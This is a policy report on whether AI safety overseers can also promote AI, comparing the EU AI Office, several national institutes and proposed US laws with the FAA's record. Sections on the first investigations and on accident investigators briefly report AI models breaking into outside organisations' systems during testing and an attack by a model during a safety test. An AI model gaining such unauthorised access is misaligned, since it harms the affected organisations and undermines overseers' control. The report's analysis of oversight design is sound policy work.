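The result depends on the American government believing that European politicians have no control over the agency. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over Ofcom's investigation of X, although ministers can't order Ofcom to drop a case. Bruegel considers such threats empty because carrying them out would be self-defeating. That may be too confident, because a government can still change the law its regulator enforces, and a foreign government may think it is worth applying pressure.

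Research on regulators outside AI gives some support for independence. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 countries, which found that people rated enforcement by formally independent authorities more highly. Other studies found that formal independence had no effect where governments kept some political control.

Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that the Commission can't be both a political body and a credible watchdog. But Bruegel's 2026 paper recommends a separate agency only for the EU's law on online platforms. It finds no strong case yet for moving AI enforcement, because the AI rules are still changing and the people who write them need the enforcers' expertise. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the office close to the Commission's lawmakers, but a much weaker one for keeping it with the officials who fund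 AI projects. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider in 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency.

### Why did the EU postpone the high-risk rules?

Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. Makers of high-risk AI must manage risks, keep records and allow for human supervision. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

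The amendment gives practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards, official guidance and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule, so companies would have faced unnecessary costs. A regulator concerned only with safety might also have accepted a delay, because inspectors can't easily judge products against unfinished standards.

However, the Commission was responsible for some of the missing guidance, and the AI Act lets it write common specifications when standards are late. The AI Office's web page also lists the amendment among "initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI", so the Commission evidently saw a change to the safety law as part of its promotional work. But the Parliament and the member states both had to agree to the change.

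The same amendment strengthened oversight in other ways. It banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Several member states, including Italy and Germany, had resisted centralising enforcement (MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback*).

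If a national authority has good reason to suspect one of these systems of breaking the law, it can ask the AI Office to act. The office may decline but must give its reasons within four months. This safeguard is useful in a combined body, where neglect is otherwise hard to see.

The amendment also lets the AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, to "foster innovation". The office may therefore help a company prepare a product for the market and later have to investigate it. The amendment promises the office adequate resources for enforcement but doesn't guarantee a particular sum, because funding is subject to the normal budget process.

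### The first investigations

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations' systems during testing. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first incident with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press. The European Commission could not yet fine either company.

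Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), drawing on a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By 9 October, about ten weeks after the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had announced that the office had sent its first requests to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

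On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act may not cover these incidents because it exempts research, which some lawyers argue includes testing before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, the loss will be due to a gap in the law and won't be evidence that officials favored the industry too much.

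### Can a promoting body enforce?

The AI Office has shown that a body with promotional duties can make formal demands of the largest AI companies soon after gaining the power to do so, but it hasn't yet finished a case. The Commission opened proceedings against X under its online platform law in December 2023 and reached its first decision against the company two years later. If AI cases take as long, a fine might not come before the end of 2028.

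In one respect, OpenAI and Anthropic are also easy for a European promoter of AI to penalize, because they are American. The FAA was responsible for encouraging the industry Boeing belonged to, whereas the AI Office mainly wants European companies to do well. McNeil describes the office's new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition, and a heavy fine on an American developer could fit that strategy well.

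Withdrawing an American model from the market would be harder, because the Commission also wants European businesses to adopt AI and many of them depend on American models. The best test would be a serious failure by Mistral, the leading French developer. If the office treated it as strictly as a similar failure by OpenAI, that would be much better evidence that promotion had not distorted enforcement.

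### Five other countries

No other government in this comparison has given its overseer powers as strong as the AI Office's.

| Country | Parent ministry | Powers | Promotional duties | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Industry ministry for the institute; Cabinet for the AI law | Government can investigate harm and give advice; no fines | The law promotes AI research and use | Guides to evaluating AI and finding its flaws (2024) |
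| South Korea | Science and ICT | Minister can investigate and order corrections; fines up to 30 million won | Support for data centres, training data and start-ups | Joint tests of AI agents with other institutes |
| India | Electronics and IT | None for the institute; ministry can make rules for online platforms | Runs the national programme to expand AI | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | None for the institute | Funding for computing and AI adoption | Voluntary code for generative AI (2023); joint tests |
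| Singapore | Digital Development and Information | None for the institute; a ministry agency licenses telecoms and media | The same agency develops those industries | Testing software; guidance on generative AI (2024) and agents (2026) |

The priority given to promotion is clearest in Japan's law of May 2025, whose full name refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI. The government wants Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the law sets no penalty for refusing. Officials can still embarrass a company or use other laws against it, and many Japanese companies take official advice seriously, so the law may have more effect than its text suggests.

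South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers both AI promotion and safety oversight and gives one minister most of the responsibility for them. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks. These rules are binding, but legislators and ministers have kept the penalties for breaking them very low. The maximum fine is about $20,000, whereas a company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion in the EU. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

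On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told companies to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The reversal suggests that promotion took priority over oversight, though the instruction also had faults of its own, as China's strict draft of 2023 did. India's instruction was vague and had an uncertain legal basis. One of the seven principles in the ministry's 2025 guidelines is "innovation over restraint".

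Singapore has combined the two functions the longest. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority regulates and develops the telecoms and media industries, and includes the country's data protection commission. The authority also supports the AI safety institute, which is based at a university. Singapore has produced more practical guidance than many larger countries, perhaps because an agency that works closely with companies knows what they can use. But the guidance is for companies willing to follow it, so it is little evidence of how the agency would treat a company that refused to cooperate.

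### Independent authorities in Europe

The AI Act leaves most enforcement against high-risk AI to national authorities, and governments have chosen different bodies. Luxembourg's government proposed making its data protection commission the main enforcer. Lithuania chose its communications regulator, although its Innovation Agency approves the organisations that certify AI products. Denmark gave the leading role to its Agency for Digital Government, which also works to digitise public services. For some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, the Act requires oversight by data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies.

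Consumer groups have pressed for independence more generally. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* describes a joint letter asking the Commission to make sure national enforcers are impartial.

Italy's experience shows both the appeal of an independent authority and why a government might avoid one. On 31 March 2023, its data protection authority announced an immediate block on ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and lack of age checks. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the decision disproportionate. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned about four weeks later. When Italy passed its own AI law in 2025, it gave most AI Act oversight to two government agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for digital policy. Both agencies also have the task of promoting AI under the law.

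The ChatGPT case is good evidence that an independent authority can act quickly against a popular product. The case concerned privacy, so it doesn't show that such an authority would be good at finding dangerous abilities in AI models. Independent authorities also don't always enforce rules vigorously. Christoph notes that some national data protection authorities have faced criticism for inconsistent enforcement and too few staff.

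### What can so few cases show?

The EU and the five countries in the table all placed at least part of their AI oversight close to AI promotion, so comparing them can't show the effect of that choice. It can show how much oversight varies among governments that made the same choice. The EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, while India's institute can only advise. Legislators' willingness to grant powers explains that difference better than the overseer's location does. Location may still affect how boldly officials use their powers.

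The national authorities in Europe are a better comparison because they enforce the same law from different parts of government. Researchers could compare how many cases each authority opens, relative to the number of AI products on its country's market, and how each treats domestic companies. But the law's main duties for high-risk AI systems don't begin until December 2027, so useful results are unlikely before 2029.

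South Korea may provide evidence sooner. It has its own developers of large models, including Naver and LG, so its science ministry could have to penalize the same companies it supports. The government has promised a grace period on fines until at least January 2027.

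## How far does the aviation comparison hold for AI?

AI overseers most resemble the FAA in how much they depend on the knowledge of the companies they oversee. The two industries differ in who suffers from a failure, how visible the harm is, what a test can prove, what the overseer can forbid, and why governments want the industry to grow. Most of these differences make combining promotion and oversight riskier for AI than it was for aviation. The main exception is that most AI institutes have no legal powers that a duty to promote the industry could weaken.

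### Who suffers when something goes wrong?

Passengers can avoid an airline they don't trust. ValuJet was flying again within four months of its grounding, but in 1997 it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name. An official who wanted aviation to grow therefore had a commercial reason to care about crashes. That reason was never very strong, because passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance and few choose a flight by the model of aircraft.

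The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, so an official who promotes AI has less commercial reason to worry about this kind of harm. This strengthens the case for separate oversight. The difference from aviation is smaller for harms to users, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. It found that public bodies did more of the checking themselves where harm to third parties could be severe, the risks were uncertain, the checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. It concludes that public bodies should take part directly in the deepest tests of AI models for critical risks. But the paper did not measure how well any of the nine systems worked, so it gives weaker support for this recommendation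 than for its account of what governments choose to do.

### Can anyone count the failures?

An airline crash is impossible to miss, and American aviation has a routine for learning from one. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates but cannot make rules, and the FAA then decides what to change. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of a Colgan Air crash in 2009, after which the FAA raised the minimum experience for co-pilots to 1,500 flying hours. That rule took four years, and an AI developer might replace its best model several times in that period.

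Aviation also learns from mistakes that don't cause a crash. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying aboard an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million, and stresses the value of anonymous reports that can't lead to punishment. NASA runs a database of voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, so they can admit a mistake without reporting it to the agency that could take away their licence.

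AI has much less incident reporting than aviation. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack won't report it, and the developer may not notice or may prefer to keep quiet. Neglect of safety is therefore harder to detect in AI, which again favours separating oversight from promotion.

However, NASA's role suggests that the people who collect reports of mistakes should also be separate from the people who punish them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should apply this principle to AI incidents by keeping reports apart from legal liability and setting up independent investigators. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty getting companies to report their mistakes even if it had no promotional duties.

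### What can a test prove?

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts the lack of numerical limits in AI regulation with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A regulator could not prove that rate through flight testing, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

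Aviation regulators rely heavily on how engineers design and document a system. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that under DO-178C, the main software standard, engineers working on the most critical software must trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a fault even if it works.

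A language model's abilities emerge from training. Developers don't write them line by line from a list of requirements, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. If they can't, the model may be safe, or they may not have tried hard enough.

Zietsman concludes that aviation's method fails for AI systems but could apply to the documents that govern them, such as a model's written instructions. However, he is promoting his own framework for checking those documents, and a model may not follow even a clear instruction.

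Aviation regulators have the same problem with AI in aircraft. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software checks don't cover the way machine learning systems learn from data. So far the industry has mostly kept AI away from anything critical. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, report that aviation permits AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and bans machine learning during flight. Because regulators can refuse permission, they can restrict AI before a perfect test for it exists.

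Even aviation's methods have limits. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the aviation standard. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that claim, because the plane's MCAS software largely did what Boeing had designed it to do. The fault was in the design, and checking code against requirements does little to catch errors in the requirements themselves.

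An overseer's motives matter more in AI than in aviation because AI has no agreed test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. If an aircraft part exceeds a numerical limit for failures, an official's enthusiasm for aviation doesn't change that. But if two evaluators disagree about whether a model gives attackers meaningful help, an official who wants the model on the market can sincerely prefer the reassuring answer. An official who cares only about safety can also sincerely prefer the alarming answer, and might delay a harmless model for months.

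### The power to say no

A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even for a test flight and must keep the flight within an agreed area. The US nuclear regulator requires a safety analysis before anyone builds a test reactor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes both rules but treats aviation and nuclear power as imperfect comparisons for AI, because harm from testing a plane or reactor usually stays more local. If that is right, the case for requiring permission is stronger for AI. Yet developers in the United States and Britain need no comparable permit to train a frontier model and use it internally.

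American drug regulation is similar to aviation regulation. The AI Now Institute argues that the Food and Drug Administration is effective largely because companies can't market a drug without its approval. Most AI institutes don't control entry to any market. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it can order a company to withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

This difference limits the damage a combined mandate can do. The US testing centre doesn't issue licences, so promoting AI can't lead it to grant them too easily. But promotion could still distort its tests and reports or come to dominate its work.

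The danger would grow if legislators turned an institute into a regulator without reconsidering its other duties. Congress did something similar with aviation in 1958, when it kept promotional wording from an older law. A duty to oppose foreign AI rules is fairly harmless in an advisory office, but it would be more dangerous in one that decides whether an American model may go on sale.

In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) think governments should keep the expert-agency model despite the differences between AI and aircraft. They expect effective oversight to require licensing, consolidated authority and the ability to intervene quickly. Their case rests on AI safety research and the record of regulation in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a good argument for giving an AI overseer legal powers, but it doesn't establish where in government the overseer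 should be.

The FAA can already regulate some uses of AI. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a Georgetown University study, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) matched possible uses of AI in aviation to the FAA's legal powers. They found that the agency could regulate AI aboard aircraft by certifying the aircraft and approving pilots' training, and could also govern AI in air traffic control, which it both runs and regulates. They argue that existing agencies can act faster than a new one, and that teaching aviation experts about AI is easier than teaching AI experts about every industry.

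The Georgetown study establishes the FAA's legal authority more clearly than its ability to use it. The agency's software checks assumed that a system would give repeatable results, and the agency did not appear to employ the AI experts it needed. Corrigan and colleagues accept that some general chatbots may fall outside every existing agency's responsibilities. Their approach suits an AI co-pilot much better than a general model that might help someone make a pathogen.

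### Promotion and rivalry between states

Aviation promotion always had aims beyond commerce. The 1958 Act mentioned national defence, and Congress has since told officials to defend American aerospace products abroad. But a delay in certifying an airliner mainly reduced its manufacturer's sales, whereas many American officials fear that a delay in AI could give China a military advantage.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that competition between countries can push developers to cut corners on safety. They suggest that independent auditors could check whether each country is keeping its promises, because rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access to their AI systems.

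Rivalry between countries increases the pressure to promote AI, but it also makes removing promotion from an institute's mandate less useful, because a president who believes the country is in a race will press for speed whatever the institute's duties are. But a government that fears foreign attacks also has a reason to find out what new models can do. Governments in a rivalry may therefore do plenty of security testing but be reluctant to publish the results or slow a company down.

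Foreign regulators, one of aviation's safeguards, could be a weaker check on AI. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, which made the FAA's position harder to defend. If the EU's AI Office withdrew an American AI model, officials in Washington could more easily dismiss the decision as an attempt to help European companies.

### Delegation is the closest parallel

The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes to the MAX mattered, much as an AI institute may rely on a developer to explain how it trained a model. In both fields, a system can also change after regulators check it. The FAA group that decided on pilot training did not know that Boeing had expanded MCAS. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

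The parallel isn't exact, because the FAA delegated to Boeing work that the law had assigned to the agency, and the agency could take that work back. AI developers were testing their own models before governments had anyone who could test them. Most AI institutes therefore start with less control over company testing than the FAA had over Boeing's.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, make the most detailed attempt to apply the MAX's lessons to AI. Under an older system, the FAA appointed engineers who were on a company's payroll but reported directly to the agency. Under the newer one, the company chose and managed them. Clark and Hadfield accept that both systems had problems, and cite government inspections that found very little supervision. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf and reviewed the work of nine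 in a year.

Under one proposal, based on two lessons from aviation, governments would give regulatory work to independent private regulators instead of the companies being regulated, and would fund oversight according to its true cost. The government would set the required results and license the private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one of them.

The MAX is better evidence against self-checking than for replacing it with checks by independent firms. An independent firm might have questioned MCAS, but it would still have relied on Boeing to tell it that the system had been expanded. It would also have depended on aircraft manufacturers for its income. Clark and Hadfield discuss credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the issuers. They blame this failure on weak government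 supervision and a lack of competition.

Their more hopeful example is a scheme in which approved private auditors inspect medical device makers on behalf of several countries at once, and governments check the auditors. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, so the scheme was popular with them, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether it worked. Both were affiliated with OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they had some connection to the industry that the private regulators they proposed would oversee.

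Experience in finance suggests that government may later take over some private oversight. American stock exchanges and dealers' associations used to regulate themselves more, but gaps in this self-regulation led Congress to expand the federal regulator's powers in 1975 (Cato Institute, 2026).

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the most sensitive AI tests and private auditors do more of the routine work. They classify aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of an audit. Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX suggests that this classification describes the FAA's formal responsibilities better than its daily work. A government could likewise make an AI institute responsible for testing and still leave most of the testing to developers.

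### Which lessons survive?

The lesson about the statute's wording is the weakest of the three possible lessons from aviation. The Los Angeles Times' *The FAA has always been cozy with the aviation industry* (2019) argues that the agency's original promotional role created a closeness to industry that persisted after its mandate changed in the 1990s. The article overstates that change, since Congress kept a duty to encourage aviation. But if early duties shape an agency's habits, wording may matter more for young AI institutes than it did for the FAA, which was 38 years old when its mandate changed.

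Having a statute at all may matter more than its exact wording. Congress had to pass a law to change the FAA's duties, but ministers could change the scope of Britain's AISI with an announcement because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, it has no basis in legislation.

Aviation's lesson about expertise applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on how AI causes harm or what powers the overseer has. An institute that can't understand a model without the developer's help will struggle to challenge the developer, even if it has no promotional duties. Private regulators would have the same weakness unless they could hire their own experts and examine the model themselves.

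The source of the budget matters largely because it determines whether an overseer can afford that expertise. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 FAA staff do work comparable to auditing, or 29 for every $1 billion of industry revenue. At that ratio, the American generative AI industry, whose 2024 revenue they put at $25 billion, would require about 720 people. The US testing centre's $10 million a year would pay for only 50 at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Revenue is a rough guide to the staff needed, since a developer can sell one model to ten times as many customers without giving testers ten times as much work, but the gap between 50 and 720 is very large.

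Money also has to go where the risk is. Clark and Hadfield note that the FAA had a dedicated office to oversee Boeing but left it out of the model it used to decide how many inspectors it needed, so a larger budget might not have put more inspectors in that office. An AI institute would make a similar mistake if it hired more people for easy tests of finished products but left developers to judge their own most powerful internal models.

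## What institutional designs could separate or balance the two functions?

Governments can keep AI promotion from weakening safety oversight in at least seven ways, ranging from one clause in a law to an independent commission. The milder designs take little to set up but depend heavily on whoever is in charge. The strongest design has become much harder to create in the United States because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies that enforce the law. Legislators can combine several designs, as most proposals in Washington do.

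### A clause that ranks safety first

The mildest design is a clause in the body's founding law that puts safety first when promotion and safety conflict. The 1958 aviation act had no such clause. An official who wants to delay a product can cite the clause in an argument with a superior, and a court may be able to enforce it. Adding it requires almost no resources, but it helps only when someone recognises a conflict, and an official who believes a model is harmless won't see one.

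Congress is close to repeating the 1958 wording for AI. H.R. 9363, a House bill to put the US testing centre into law, would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it three activities. Two are measuring AI risks and helping companies and agencies share information about them. In the first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the third was to "ensure" continued American leadership in AI. Six days later, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) softened this to supporting activities that ensure that leadership. Neither version ranks the three activities by priority.

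The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3952, would give the centre the narrower mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI. But the centre's 17 functions would still include finding techniques "to promote the development of artificial intelligence". The bill would also create a testing programme shared with the Energy Department, which officials would judge by how much collaboration it encouraged and how it affected the use of AI in business and government. Neither measure counts dangerous flaws, so the programme's managers would have a reason to favour tests that reassure customers.

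Of the centre's current duties, opposing foreign rules is the hardest to reconcile with testing, and neither bill includes it. However, the House bill lets the director take any other action needed for the centre's activities, and a director could argue that lobbying against European rules supports American leadership. Congress could prevent this by adding a short list of prohibited activities.

### Separate units inside one department

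With internal separation, the official who seeks a company's investment does not supervise the people who test its models. This arrangement costs less than creating a separate agency because the units can share computers and lawyers. However, the same minister still settles disputes between the units.

The House bill takes a small step in this direction. It would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre to another part of the department or make it a separate agency. The study would be optional, and either change would keep the centre within Commerce. A provision letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office may be more useful, because it would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to suppress a worrying result.

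Officials can easily bypass formal reporting lines. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office. Rules on separation therefore need to cover informal instructions too. For example, they could require testers to keep a record of every outside official who contacts them about a particular model.

The House bill also separates testing from regulation, perhaps too completely. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company gave the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This might make companies more open, much as NASA's confidential reporting system encourages pilots to admit mistakes. But if a company handed over a model and testers found that it gave real help with making a pathogen, the company could argue that the finding rests on information it supplied, so no regulator may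 act on it. Congress could avoid that argument by protecting what companies volunteer about their own mistakes but not the centre's test results.

### A duty to publish findings

A duty to publish requires a testing body to release its findings by a deadline, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details. This makes neglect easier to see and gives staff a legal basis for objecting to an order to keep quiet, such as the June 2026 instruction to CAISI to pause its public reports.

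Publishing a detailed report may help an attacker, and companies may share less if they expect bad publicity. A law could reduce these risks by requiring only a short public summary, as long as a committee of Congress receives the full report and there is a written reason for anything the summary leaves out.

Neither bill requires the centre to publish test results. The House committee approved its bill 16 days after the first news of the halt, yet the bill leaves publication to the director's discretion. The first version required the director to publish standards and guidelines, but the amended version dropped that requirement. Under the Senate bill, a company would decide which of its own information was confidential, and only the company and the centre could see it. The centre could publish combined figures that didn't identify anyone, but it has testing agreements with only five developers,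 so an average would tell customers very little about any of their products.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would put more of the duty on companies. Developers would publish evaluation results when they released a model, and a regulator would publish every developer's safety plan. Companies would also report every three months, mostly in confidence, on how far AI had automated their own research. If an administration silenced its testers, some information would still be public, but the public would be relying on results written by the companies.

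### A protected budget and a fixed-term head

With multi-year funding, a minister cannot quickly punish an overseer's harsh report with a budget cut. A fixed term gives the overseer's head similar protection. This addresses a real problem, since the US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The drawback is that a government may be stuck with a poor director or a budget that no longer suits the technology.

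The House bill would provide neither kind of protection. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee then approved the bill unanimously.

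The law would also expire after five years. That would force Congress to review the centre's work, but it would give any company unhappy with the centre a date by which to lobby for its closure.

Industry fees can also protect an overseer's budget. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from an AI safety advocacy group, suggests that the regulator charge the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does. Fees free an overseer from annual budget fights but can make it dependent on the companies that pay them. If five developers funded the overseer equally and one moved its work abroad, the overseer would lose a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy and a cash reserve would reduce that risk.

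### How *Trump v. Slaughter* limits independence

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because keeping Slaughter did not fit the administration's priorities. The FTC's founding law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the dismissal and overturn a 91-year-old precedent, as reported in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

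In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to one president, officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. The majority applied this reasoning to FTC members because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

The ruling would almost certainly also apply to an American AI regulator that licensed models or fined developers. Congress could still separate the regulator from officials who promote exports by putting it outside the Commerce Department, but could not give it most forms of legal protection from the president. For example, Congress could give the regulator's head a five-year term, but the president could end it at any time.

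The Federal Reserve, whose role resembles that of the early national banks, is one of two possible exceptions the Court left. The same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove a Fed governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new AI agency could hardly claim a similar history.

The other exception is more promising for AI testing. The Court contrasted enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may serve Congress rather than the president. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of a body that only tested models and reported the results, especially if it put that body outside the executive departments. CAISSI is inside one, so it is less likely to benefit. Under the ruling, the more power Congress gives an AI overseer over companies, the less it can protect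 that overseer from the president.

One argument for the Court's position is that voters can punish a president for bad oversight but cannot directly punish a commissioner. The Court also argued that officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress. That worry is reasonable, since members of Congress from timber states pressed the Forest Service to cut more trees. But being part of a department under the president did not protect the Forest Service from that pressure.

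None of this binds other countries. Britain or the European Union could still protect the head of an AI regulator by law.

### An independent accident investigator

An independent investigator, like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), means an overseer doesn't have to judge its own mistakes. Britain's AISI faced a mild version of that problem when it investigated an attack by Mythos 5 during one of AISI's own tests. AISI knew the test best and published its findings, but an outsider would have had less reason to overlook mistakes in how AISI set up the test.

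Chatzipanagiotis proposes applying this design to AI, with independent investigators of AI incidents in the EU. An investigator would need the power to obtain a company's records, and the company would need a duty to keep them, because a failed AI model leaves no physical evidence. The investigator also could not decide who should pay compensation, because companies' lawyers would then tell engineers to say as little as possible. The main drawback is that another organisation would be competing for scarce experts.

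The House and Senate bills don't create an investigator. Under ARI's plan, developers would report incidents to the government, and the regulator could then examine those incidents. It might investigate a company whose safety plan it had approved.

The NTSB's independence is now in doubt. Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without explanation, although the board's law has the same wording on removal as the FTC's, according to Democracy Forward, which represents Brown in court. The board then had nearly 1,250 open U.S. investigations, according to a letter from the Office of Sen. Warner (2025). The Senate later voted 50 to 45 to confirm John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive, to Brown's seat (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026)).

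In March 2026 the White House dismissed a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, alleging misconduct. Inman called the dismissal a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*).

These dismissals don't show that the board has softened any report. After *Slaughter*, the board has a better claim to protection from removal than the FTC does because it mostly investigates and recommends, but the Court has not decided whether its members are protected. The vote on Brown's replacement suggests that Senate confirmation is a weak safeguard when the president's party controls the Senate.

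### A regulator advised by a separate technical institute

The British committee of MPs leaned towards this design, in which an institute measures the risks and a regulator decides what companies may do. The regulator then has the power to act on a bad test result. But both bodies need experts, since a regulator that can't judge the institute's advice will depend on the institute rather than on the developers.

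ARI's plan is the most detailed American version. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, and CAISI would provide technical analysis. The rules would cover only developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. If enough good private auditors emerged, ARI would let approved ones take over much of the compliance checking, but government examiners would always judge whether the plans were good enough. Keeping that judgment in government is a sensible lesson to draw from the 737 MAX.

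In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to immediately stop developing or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A judge could therefore restrain officials who had overreacted or wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

Congress could bar the regulator from lowering safety margins from one review to the next, or from removing a category of risk listed in the law. This would work like a clause ranking safety first, but would bind the regulator more tightly. It could also lock in mistakes. To relax a needlessly strict standard, the regulator would have to show that the change did not reduce safety, which is hard without an agreed test.

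ARI would allow Congress to put all of this in the Commerce Department. If Congress did, the department that promotes AI exports would also set the safety standards, and much of the benefit of separation would depend on one Secretary.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader bill with the same problem. It would have the centre in the Commerce Department certify the private auditors who check developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Certifying auditors is a regulator's job, so Congress ought to settle the centre's promotional duties before giving it that job.

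The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them with fees collected from AI companies and assign one to each job, so a company could not choose a lenient one. The Federation argues that *Slaughter* makes this more necessary, because presidents will have more influence over agencies. However, a president could probably also dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders, who would decide which auditors got work. The fees would also be voluntary, so a company could leave after a harsh audit unless its customers or the law required one.

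### An independent commission or a new department

A commission belongs to no department and divides power among several members, whose terms end in different years so that no single appointment can change its direction. This design is meant to protect oversight from the head of government and from ministers who want growth. However, a commission can be slow to decide, and it has no cabinet minister to argue for its budget.

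ControlAI proposed a commission separate from the US Department of Commerce, with commissioners drawn almost equally from the two main parties. It would license the training of large models, the data centres that train them and the products built on them. An attached board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

ControlAI wrote its proposal while the US centre was still called the AI Safety Institute, before *Slaughter*. After that ruling, a president could dismiss every commissioner from the other party. A commission would still have the advantage of being separate from export promotion, but it would keep its party balance only if the president allowed it.

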